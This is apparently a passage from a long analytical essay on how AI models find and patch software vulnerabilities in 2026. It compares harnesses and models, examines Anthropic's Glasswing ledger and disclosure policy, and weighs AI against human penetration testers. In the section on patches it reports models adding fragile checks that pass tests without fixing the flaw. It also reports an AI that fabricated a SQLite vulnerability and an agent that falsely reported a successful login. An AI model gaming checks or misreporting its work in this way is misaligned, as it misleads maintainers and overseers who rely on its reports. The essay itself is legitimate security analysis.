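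This answers the objection fairly well for simple flaws. A tiny model with a crude harness, searching a whole kernel, led people to real bugs that nobody had reported. The answer is weaker for harder flaws. Fort does not report that nano-analyzer found the OpenBSD flaw, and he says it would probably miss many of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full product had found. People and unnamed assistants also did the last step, picking out the real bugs, which is a large part of a vulnerability researcher's job.

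A few days later another security company, Semgrep, tested the objection directly. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw and asked each model to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts per flaw. No answer was completely correct. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function every time, but only once as its main finding. The models did far better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the FreeBSD flaw in eight of eight attempts, although Gemini still missed the OpenBSD one every time.

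Semgrep took this as evidence that finding a flaw is far harder than recognising one. But eight attempts are few compared with Anthropic's roughly one thousand runs on OpenBSD. If a model had a 1% chance of finding the flaw on each attempt, it would fail eight times in a row about 92% of the time. Semgrep also did not run Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so its test can't show how much better that model would have done.

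Both tests tried GPT-5.4 on the same FreeBSD flaw. With Semgrep's plain request, the model found the faulty function in two of eight attempts on the whole file. With nano-analyzer's briefing, tuned prompts and review, it found the flaw in three of three. The samples are tiny, and AISLE wrote its prompts for exactly this class of memory error, but building such knowledge into the prompts is what Fort means by a system. Vidoc Security, which also sells security tools, reached a similar conclusion after running GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in a workflow that fed them the code in chunks. Semgrep also found that models did better when ordinary software first picked out the suspicious places.

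clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* (2026), an independent rerun of nano-analyzer, best shows what such a harness adds. It covers about 50 FreeBSD files and two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. At first both models seemed to miss the flaw. Google's Gemma 4 31B reported a length check that wasn't in the code, and GPT-OSS-20b confirmed the finding in only one of three review rounds. But on repeated runs Gemma caught the flaw all 17 times, and with GPT-OSS-20b the finding passed review in 11 of 14 runs.

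Gemma's first run still produced mostly false reports. Of the 30 findings that survived review, clearbluejar found only one real defect when he read them all against the code, and it was not the one he was looking for. He then added a stage in which the same model traced each finding back to check whether an outsider could reach the faulty code. This cut the findings a person had to read from 30 to 5, though most or all of the five were probably still false. When he separately gave this stage the real FreeBSD flaw, it kept the flaw in all five trials.

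### AISLE's record of CVEs

Fort also replied by pointing to AISLE's results on real software. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* (2026), he counted only public advisories and claimed that AISLE matched Mythos at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. By his count, Anthropic and AISLE each had three CVEs in FreeBSD that spring. The advisory for OpenSSL's April release credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE had more than 200 CVEs in total. A group at the University of California, Berkeley that tracks discoveries by AI agents ranked it first in three of eight categories, while Anthropic and Google led one each.

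Someone scanned curl with Mythos and sent its developers five "confirmed" issues, but they accepted only one, which was of low severity. According to AISLE, its own system later found six of the ten flaws awaiting publication in curl at the end of August, after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had reported none. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said he was seeing the same in Linux: "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow..."

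Maintainers accepted these flaws as real, so the record is far better evidence than Fort's tests on isolated functions. It also shows that AISLE's product can search a whole codebase. But the advisories don't show which models it used, how much computing or human work went into each discovery, or how many reports the maintainers rejected. In Fort's tests, cheap models recognised flaws only after someone else had searched for them, and the CVEs came from a whole company using models of unknown strength, so neither shows cheap models doing the search themselves.

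Finding flaws in a program that Mythos has already scanned doesn't clearly show that AISLE's system is better, either. A second search usually turns up something new, even with the same tools. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and software twice each on one codebase in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, and an average run recovered only 68% to 91% of what the same combination found in its two runs combined. AISLE might have found its extra flaws because it had a better system, searched longer, or just searched again.

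### What early users noticed

Companies that tried the new models in the spring gave accounts that fit parts of both views. Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber saw greater speed and scale but no new kinds of attack. Executives at the security companies Cisco and Zscaler said the biggest gains were in handling complexity, such as analysing large codebases and connecting separate flaws. Isaac Evans, Semgrep's chief executive, said the OpenAI model could recognise its own mistakes in a way that earlier models couldn't, and had shown that a supposed false alarm at Semgrep was a real vulnerability. Those are improvements in the models, but Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, said the models worked best "with a mature organization, mature red teamers and a harness" (red teamers attack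 their own employer's systems to test them).

These are impressions from people who sell security products, and OpenAI gave Semgrep a grant to evaluate its model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes in more detail a pipeline for deciding where to look in Firefox, removing duplicates, tracking bugs and getting fixes to users. Mozilla started with small experiments on Opus 4.6, which already found a significant number of unknown flaws, according to the trade publication PPC Land. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla put it into the same pipeline. Mozilla says the full pipeline is necessary to make a model useful at scale, and that each better model improves every part of it, from finding possible bugs to writing the test cases that prove them.

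Mozilla's tenfold increase is close to a comparison of different models in the same harness, although the pipeline was also growing during those months.

### Swapping models and harnesses

A proper experiment would run every model in every harness, with the same budget, on several large codebases whose flaws nobody has published, and have outsiders check all the findings. If Fort is right, changing the harness should alter the results at least as much as changing the model. If the results depend mostly on the model, a strong model should do well in any sensible harness and a weak one should do badly in all of them. Several teams published parts of this experiment between August and November 2026.

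Changing only the model makes a large difference. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested models on a working TypeScript business program whose flaws were not public. Fifteen of the models ran in the same simple agent software with the same instructions, and they averaged between 11.5 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and 121 (GLM-5.3) confirmed security flaws per run. Without the two weakest models, the range was still 46.5 to 121. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), models given only a standard prompt found between 6.7% and 38.2% of 144 known flaws of one kind, in which a website shows a user someone else's records.

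Changing only the harness can matter as much as changing the model. Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, and the share of flaws it found varied by a factor of 6.5. The company concluded that the harness is "a bigger lever than the model", but its best and worst models differed by almost as much, a factor of 5.7. One of the harnesses was Semgrep's own product, designed for this sort of flaw.

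*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a narrower task. Agents were given 60 places deep inside real C and C++ programs and had to write an input that would make the program reach each one in a particular way. GLM-5.2 succeeded 41.7% of the time in Claude Code and 10.0% in a general-purpose harness called Terminus 2. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 35.0% of the time in Claude Code, 16.7% in its own maker's harness and 3.7% in Terminus 2, even though it made more than three times as many tool calls in Terminus 2 as in its maker's harness. The gap between GLM-5.2's two scores, 31.7 percentage points, was as large as the gap between the best and worst of seven models in Claude Code, which scored 55.0% and 23.3%. However, reaching a chosen piece of code is only one part of finding a flaw, and each agent had one try per task.

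The best harness for one model may be a poor choice for another. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses, giving them whole codebases and descriptions of the known flaws to locate. Of the 31 hardest cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash located seven in OpenHands and three in Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 located two in OpenHands and four in Claude Code. In the third harness, all three models located five. With only 31 cases, these differences are weak evidence.

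Ordinary programming seems less sensitive to the surrounding system than vulnerability research is. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a November 2026 paper on coding agents, tested four models on 58 series of programming requests, using three general-purpose harnesses and a minimal one. None of the general-purpose harnesses improved any model's score over the minimal one. Vulnerability research may depend more on specialised knowledge and tools, which general-purpose harnesses don't supply.

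The most useful result for this dispute is about which models a harness helps. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models a bare request to look for vulnerabilities, then detailed instructions with a list of common flaws and advice on avoiding false alarms, and finally the same instructions with an automatically generated map of how the program's functions connect. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws per run:

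| Model | Bare request | Detailed instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

Adding the instructions and map to the bare request improved Gemma's severity-weighted results by 86% and GPT-5.5's by 2%. Most of the improvement came from the instructions, and the map helped only Gemma. With good instructions, Composer caught up with GPT-5.5, a much more expensive model. But Gemma at its best found less than a third of what GPT-5.5 found with the bare request. A harness can apparently close a small gap between models but not a very large one.

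These numbers are limited evidence because they come from one codebase and two runs, and a model's score with the bare request could shift by a third from one run to the next. Even with the bare request, the harness picked the files beforehand and had the model recheck its findings afterwards, so this condition did not test a model on its own. The instructions also barred the models from running the code, so the study leaves out debuggers, fuzzers and sanitizers, which may be the parts of a harness that help a strong model most.

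None of these comparisons tested Mythos in more than one harness. Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's security product, where it found 13.9% of the flaws, fewer than most of the other models. That product looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its results by a different method, so the low figure could be due to the harness, the scoring or the model.

Newer models also make it harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes asking OpenAI's model to find flaws in zlib, a compression library that people have reviewed so thoroughly that reading it again rarely helps. Without being told how to proceed, the model judged that reading the code would waste effort and built its own fuzzing tools. Earlier models with the same goal had tended to read the code and flag whatever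 looked suspicious. Researchers making future comparisons would have to decide whether to count such tools as part of the harness or as the model's work.

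## The case that checking and repair set the limit

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the software have a repaired copy. In an open-source project, according to the security consultancy SRLabs, the maintainers have to accept the report, someone has to merge a fix, the project has to release it, and everyone who builds on the project has to adopt that release. People still do much of this work, and their number has not grown nearly as fast as the number of findings. If that is right, better tools for finding flaws mostly add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be checked and fixed.

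Anthropic, which sells models that find vulnerabilities, agrees with much of this. In May 2026 it wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch the ones AI had found. This view suits the company because it assumes that the finding is going well, but the company also publishes the figures that its critics use against it.

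### A record year for vulnerabilities

The organisations that number software flaws recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), published on the French site Clubic, attributes this count to VulnCheck. Most of the growth seems to have come since the start of August, when the US national database held 45,207 flaws for the year, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* (Olivier, 2026). The two counts may not cover exactly the same entries, but together they suggest about 6,500 new flaws a month until August and about 15,000 a month since.

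The number of fixes in Microsoft's monthly updates rose just as steeply. The October update fixed 1,413 flaws (Kovacs, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, 2026; Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). That was more than Microsoft had fixed in any earlier full year; the old record was 1,261, in 2020. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the November update added 1,093 and brought the year's total above 5,100, when a year earlier the company had averaged around 100 a month. Roughly two-thirds of the 5,100 came in September, October and November. Other companies saw similar jumps. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July, up from 309 in July 2025.

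Microsoft credits large language models for the volume, and VulnCheck says researchers found most of this year's flaws with AI's help. Microsoft sells AI and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and outsiders can't easily check either claim because a CVE entry doesn't have to include how the flaw was found. Few entries name an AI developer. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published by early November, and adding AISLE's 200 or so would still leave the share below 1%. If AI did help find most of the rest, it was mainly used inside software companies or by researchers who didn't publicize it.

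The timing still makes the claim believable. Several large companies saw the number of flaws they found multiply within months of each other, just after the models improved, and it is hard to think of another cause big enough. The rise is therefore good evidence that AI matters. It is poor evidence that AI works alone, because "with AI's help" could mean that an agent did everything or that a researcher asked a chatbot to explain one function. A company that suddenly searches its own code much harder will also find more flaws by any method.

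Some entries in the catalogues are also wrong. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes a supposed flaw in SQLite with the maximum severity score of 10. An AI had made the flaw up, but NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre all repeated the warning, and SQLite's creator had to persist to get the entry withdrawn. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that NIST moved about 29,000 backlogged CVEs to "Not Scheduled", in effect conceding that it can't keep up with the checking.

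Microsoft's figures also count against the idea that repair has a fixed limit. The company went from about 100 fixes a month to more than 1,400. It could presumably do so because it had the money, engineers and test systems, and the authority to change its own code, and perhaps because models wrote some of the patches. Part of the burden then moved to its customers. Krebs on Security notes that corporate security teams often have to test individual updates before installing them across a network, in case a fix breaks other software, and that experts have warned of the strain. Because attackers use only a small share of the flaws, specialists quoted in both articles advise dealing with those first.

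### What Anthropic's ledger counts

The shortage is easiest to measure in volunteer-run software, because Anthropic keeps a ledger for Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos Preview. The partners include Apple, Google and Microsoft. At the launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners can spend the credits on repairs as well as searches, but the ratio still suggests that Anthropic expected searches to cost more than repairs.

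The ledger covers only flaws in open-source projects that Anthropic reports itself. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German site about AI, points out, whatever Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly fixes does not appear there. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger as of 2 November:

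| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

VulnCheck unfairly compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings that Anthropic claims, and calls the resulting share of about 0.6% "a staggering failure". Anthropic defines those 37,966 "candidates" as every distinct crash or guess at a vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage. More than 30,000 of them are not on the ledger, and maintainers can't repair something that nobody has told them about. VulnCheck also describes the 7,349 entries as "made public", although most reveal neither the flaw nor the project. The wording on Anthropic's dashboard is easy to misread in this way. In May, Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, had to explain to readers that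 "disclosed" there meant reported to the maintainers, not published.

A fairer comparison uses only the findings that maintainers have received. About 4% of these are fixed according to the ledger, and 12% according to Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 fixes instead of 217. The dashboard includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers later released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. One guess is that the ledger registers fixes later, since Anthropic's policy has been to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. Anthropic acknowledges that neither number shows how many users have installed the fixes.

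The choice of count changes the trend even more. In VulnCheck's most damaging comparison, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes between early September and early November. In September, Garrity had also quoted the dashboard's larger count of fixes, which then stood at 421. By that measure, maintainers released 208 more fixes in about two months, which is still slow next to 12,000 new findings but well above 15.

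VulnCheck also misreads the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 over the same period, as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic held on to them. In Anthropic's glossary, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. If others already knew about the bug, the entry counts as withdrawn. The duplicates still reflect somewhat poorly on Anthropic. They make up more than a fifth of the ledger, and Anthropic says it had already reported many of them, so some maintainers must have read about the same bug more than once. Sorting out duplicates before reporting them is part of the checking that is in short supply.

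### How much of the backlog is delay

The share of reported flaws that are fixed can stay low even if maintainers eventually repair everything, because new reports keep arriving. The newest findings that Anthropic had already reported to maintainers date from 31 October, two days before the count, and no project could reasonably have fixed those in time. Anthropic made this argument in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. It said that most of the reports were well inside the 90-day window and that it was probably missing some fixes that projects had released without an advisory. But it also blamed an already overloaded system, to which its own reports were adding. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

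More than five months of figures help to separate delay from overload. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) has the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic's dashboard has them for 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
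| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The fixed share doubled from 6% to 12%, as expected if fixes were simply delayed. But the number of reported findings without a fix tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% in May to 71% in November, although some of the unanswered ones had probably only just arrived.

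The first batch, the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, gives a stronger test. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in that batch, which is certainly too generous, about 970 of the reports, or 60%, would have gone more than five months without a fix that Anthropic knew of. Some were presumably false alarms, repeats, or real bugs that the maintainers decided to leave alone, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But it is hard to explain so many unfixed reports this way, and Anthropic said in November that it had not yet published some serious reports that had passed its deadline. The ledger would settle the matter better if Anthropic published the share of each month's reports fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days.

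In May the company also said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only patched flaws. At the time, 455 of the 530 serious flaws were still unpatched, and their eventual delays would raise the average.

Many findings are held up before maintainers hear about them. The security firms that work for Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were repeats or already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The number of candidates without outside review grew by half in those months, to over 31,000, even though the number reviewed more than tripled.

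Checking a reported flaw is slow because its severity can depend on details that aren't obvious from the source code alone. Mythos Preview rated one flaw in Temporal Server, a system for coordinating long-running tasks, as critical because an attacker could interfere with other customers' work. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10. To use the flaw, an attacker would already need to control an area of the system holding a privileged internal credential.

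Companies that receive these findings seem to recognise the problem. Echo, which sells software supply chain security, surveyed more than 80 senior US security leaders in July. Help Net Security reports that 37% said the biggest barrier to improvement was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix, and only 11% planned to invest next in more scanning. Echo has a commercial interest in that answer, but VulnCheck had heard much the same in June from product security teams and open-source projects.

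A slower approach may get more flaws fixed per report. KIberblick's founder also runs a small AI-assisted search of open-source projects, which has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and 80% of those findings have been fixed. KIberblick attributes this to checking every finding and attaching reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. The article is partly an advertisement for the service, and the projects may have been unusually responsive. Taking the same care at Anthropic's scale would also require far more reviewers than Anthropic has.

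### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before the article appeared, so its answer has to be inferred from two changes it announced in October and November. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, Anthropic wrote that it had found over 29,000 candidates but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand, and that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The new free service, OSS Scanner, regularly scans the code of projects that sign up and sends the findings straight to the maintainers.

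This removes Anthropic's reviewers from the process, but someone still has to check the reports. VulnCheck objects that the scanner shifts that work to the volunteers Glasswing had promised to help. Curl's developers had rejected 19 of the 34 reports that were public when VulnCheck wrote. But projects choose to join, and maintainers who know their own code may judge a finding faster than an outside firm can. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile probably depends on how many false reports come with each real one.

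Anthropic's second change shortens its disclosure deadlines, which seems at first to make things worse. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from 1 January 2027 Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw, and 45 days for any other flaw. If a project doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch exists, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full technical details. Maintainers with overdue serious reports will get 30 more days before Anthropic publishes those too.

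The company argues that the old deadlines assumed that people would write the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. It says it now sees more flaws being rediscovered. If that is right, three months of silence protect users less than they used to, because someone else with a good model may already know about the flaw. This argument about the danger of waiting holds up, but volunteers have no more time to write fixes than they did before.

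The new deadlines have exceptions for software that is difficult to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that need a change to an internet standard. They also do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, including the scanner's. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow. Anthropic has also promised to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports, and to include a patch or a workaround with each report where it can. This approach therefore depends heavily on whether models write good patches.

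### Repairs written by models

One line could fix the caption flaw in the photo library, but the model might still get it wrong. It could add the missing check to the caption routine and overlook a second routine that copies the photo's title in the same unsafe way. It could reject the exact file used as the proof of concept but let a slightly different one through. Or it could refuse every caption over a hundred characters, which would stop the attack but also reject many valid photos.

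In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, which makes a password manager, looked for such mistakes by asking OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. The flaws had severity scores from 7.8 to 10 and were in the Chrome browser, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the messaging system Apache ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. The software's developers had disclosed them between late March and mid-May 2026, recently enough that the models had probably not seen the answers in training.

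The models worked in one of three modes. They wrote a patch in a single attempt, could test a patch with a checking program and revise it, or could explore freely. The researchers also varied the instructions by imitating different developers' writing styles and changing how complete and correct the information was. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

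By that standard, both models had a low success rate across the scenarios. The researchers had predicted that more than 30% of attempts would leave the flaw open or create a new one, and they describe the results as worse than expected. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable routes through the code. They added fragile checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause, and sometimes changed the program's behaviour in subtle ways. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that a highly automated repair system is currently more likely to do this kind of harm, or to hide a flaw, than to fix it. They still consider models useful when skilled engineers who know the code supervise them closely.

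The study deserves to be taken seriously, partly because the researchers also checked whether each model had tried to look up the official patch, and left those attempts out of the main results. But they deliberately chose difficult cases, in which the official repair involved several files, functions or routes through the code. The results are therefore weak evidence about one-line fixes, which may be much more common. Some of the instructions were deliberately poor, which probably lowered the overall rate. The two models also did most of the grading, each marking its own patches and the other's, and people reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Both companies have since released stronger models.

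The study also compared the patches with the repairs the developers finally shipped rather than with an engineer's first attempt. That could be a demanding standard, because an expert's first repair can be inadequate too, as Heelan's was.

### Evidence that models can repair well

The best controlled evidence against this view is still the DARPA final of August 2025, where the competing systems ran unattended and repaired about four planted flaws for every five they found. Those flaws were artificial and probably simpler than 1Password's six, but the models were much older.

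Larger numbers come from companies repairing their own code. In three weeks in spring 2026, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that proposes fixes, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this went faster than its open-source work largely because a company can change its own code directly, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer and go through coordinated disclosure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports even more fixes inside Anthropic, though "security issues" may include much besides vulnerabilities. Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox suggest that a well-staffed team can keep up with Mythos Preview, but the number doesn't separate patches written by a model from those written by people.

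OpenAI has made the most ambitious bet on automated repair. In June 2026 it announced Project Daybreak, in which it and its partners aim to "Patch the Planet". So far the project is better evidence of what OpenAI thinks models can do than of what they have done. Mierczuk and colleagues used two of the project's patches as a case study and argue that their testing tool would have helped defenders see the limits of its AI-written repairs. Two patches are far too few to judge the whole project by, especially since critics chose them.

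These results conflict less than they seem to, because the companies counted patches that somebody had accepted, while 1Password asked whether patches were complete. An engineer in a hurry can accept a patch that blocks the reported attack but leaves another open. Models may also do well on the ordinary flaws that make up most of a company's backlog and badly on complicated ones. To find out, someone could apply 1Password's standard to a random sample of the AI-written patches that companies have accepted and to patches that people wrote for similar flaws. If the two groups did about equally well, maintainers could spend their time reviewing patches instead of writing them, which would shorten the queue but not remove it.

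## Whether models do better than human experts

Wired's claim that models are beginning to surpass people could mean that they find more real flaws per hour than experts do, find each one at lower cost, find subtler flaws, or find flaws that people had looked for and missed. A model can easily do better than experts on one of these measures and worse on another. Suppose an expert spends a day on the photo library and reports the caption flaw and one other, both real. A model given the same day reports fifteen flaws, of which five are real. The model found more real flaws and probably cost less, but it also sent the maintainers ten false reports and missed the caption flaw.

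The evidence is strongest for flaws that no person had reported. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. But that doesn't show that a good researcher with the same $20,000 budget would have missed it, because nobody knows how many people had studied that code closely. In *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) looked at programs whose flaws they could date. They found that between July and October 2026, severe flaws at least ten years old came to light at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before, though most of that increase tracked the general rise in reports.

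There is less evidence on whether models find subtler flaws than human experts do. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), most documented AI discoveries are flaws such as memory errors, which AI developers target because a machine can confirm them. Some of these are very subtle, but there is little evidence about flaws that only someone who understands the software's purpose would recognise.

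Lbath and colleagues also conclude that agents have reached "expert" correctness, but this measures only the share of an agent's reports that are correct. An agent counts as expert if that share matches the published rate for human experts, or is about nine in ten where no such rate exists. The researchers chose this measure because anyone can check a report, whereas nobody knows how many flaws an agent has missed in real software. Missed flaws therefore don't affect the score, so an agent that reported one real flaw and overlooked a hundred would get a perfect score.

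A more direct test gives agents and people the same task, but the people may not be experts. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers, puts comparisons with students and with experts in the same category. At least two direct comparisons were public by April, when Stamos said models had overtaken people at finding bugs. One involved professionals and the other mostly students, and neither tested quite what he claimed.

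### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

The most realistic comparison took place on a live university network in 2025. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), mainly from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in about 8,000 machines belonging to a computer science department. In a penetration test, a client asks someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and four days of access, and worked for up to about ten hours. Seven of the ten had previously found flaws that received CVEs.

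The researchers also built their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that work on several targets at once. A separate stage tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours each but counted only the first ten hours of each run.

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 8 for a critical flaw to 1 for a minor observation, and for difficulty. The difficulty points were based on two ratings from 1 to 10, one for discovering the flaw and one for exploiting it. A participant who exploited the flaw received the sum of both ratings. One who only confirmed it received the discovery rating minus a fifth of the exploitation rating. A critical flaw rated 3 on both scales was therefore worth 14 points if exploited and 10.4 if only confirmed.

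The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. Its position looks quite different on the separate measures:

| Measure | ARTEMIS's result | Rank among ARTEMIS and the ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 95.2 | 2nd |
| Severity points | 54 | 2nd |
| Difficulty points | 41.2 | 3rd |
| Valid findings | 9 | 3rd |
| Share of findings that were valid | 82% | 10th |

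The only person to beat ARTEMIS scored 111.4 but had a head start, having studied the public part of the network extensively before receiving the official equipment. Another participant made 13 valid findings and earned more severity points than anyone else, but finished behind ARTEMIS because of a low difficulty score. Clients usually care most about weaknesses that are easy to exploit, but Lin and colleagues deliberately gave points for difficulty to reward technical skill. That is reasonable in a study of ability, but it helped ARTEMIS finish second. Lin and colleagues had also designed ARTEMIS, so they were scoring their own agent.

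The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The abstract's lower figure of $18 an hour is for a version that ran only on OpenAI's GPT-5 and came seventh overall, behind five of the people. Only 6 of that version's 11 findings were valid, but over ten hours its models cost about $30 per valid finding, compared with about $66 for the better version. At $60 an hour, a professional working the full ten hours would have cost about $87 per valid finding on average, though the two most productive people would have cost only $46. The ARTEMIS figures exclude the cost of the researchers who watched the agents throughout and the work of rejecting false reports.

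Some of those false reports came from mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten people found that they could take control of Windows machines through a web page, while ARTEMIS reported only minor misconfigurations of the same system and moved on. But working from the command line sometimes helped. Both versions of ARTEMIS, but none of the people, got into an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to open.

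ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once. One of the best human participants noticed a promising server, put it aside and never returned to it. But the best participants were more likely to dig deeper after a discovery, while ARTEMIS tended to submit its finding immediately. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it mainly struggled to recognise weaknesses, since it could usually carry out the technical steps.

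The study's main limitations are that it was short and small. A typical penetration test lasts one or two weeks, and Lin and colleagues say they had too few participants for a meaningful statistical test. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. The ten people together found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed, so the nine flaws that a single agent found could be a small part of the total.

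The study is only indirect evidence for Wired's claim, because most of its findings were default passwords, missing logins and outdated software rather than new flaws in source code. On average, the professionals rated their skill at 7.4 out of 10 for attacking websites but only 4.9 for exploiting compiled programs, which is closer to the work on OpenBSD and FFmpeg. ARTEMIS might have done better or worse against specialists in that kind of work.

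### Students and agents on the same puzzles

A competition makes it easier to give everyone the same tasks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour event at a university with 17 security puzzles. Solving a puzzle reveals a short text, called a flag, that proves the solution. The organisers wrote all the puzzles for the event, so the models could not have read the answers.

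Forty-one of the 95 competitors joined the study and received an AI assistant that ran on Claude and other models. Most were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a competition, and only three rated themselves highly enough to count as experts. The researchers then ran four agents on the same puzzles, each with three Claude models, and allowed up to three attempts per puzzle.

The best agent, a company's private system using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 puzzles and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points. That would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in model use. The same agent scored only 1,100 points with the much weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.

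An AI assistant did not reliably make the students competitive with the agents. The students often gave the assistant an entire puzzle with little explanation, and some beginners kept asking for new answers in the hope that one would work. People experienced with AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for inexperienced people. Tang and colleagues conclude that the students' instructions often limited the results more than the model did.

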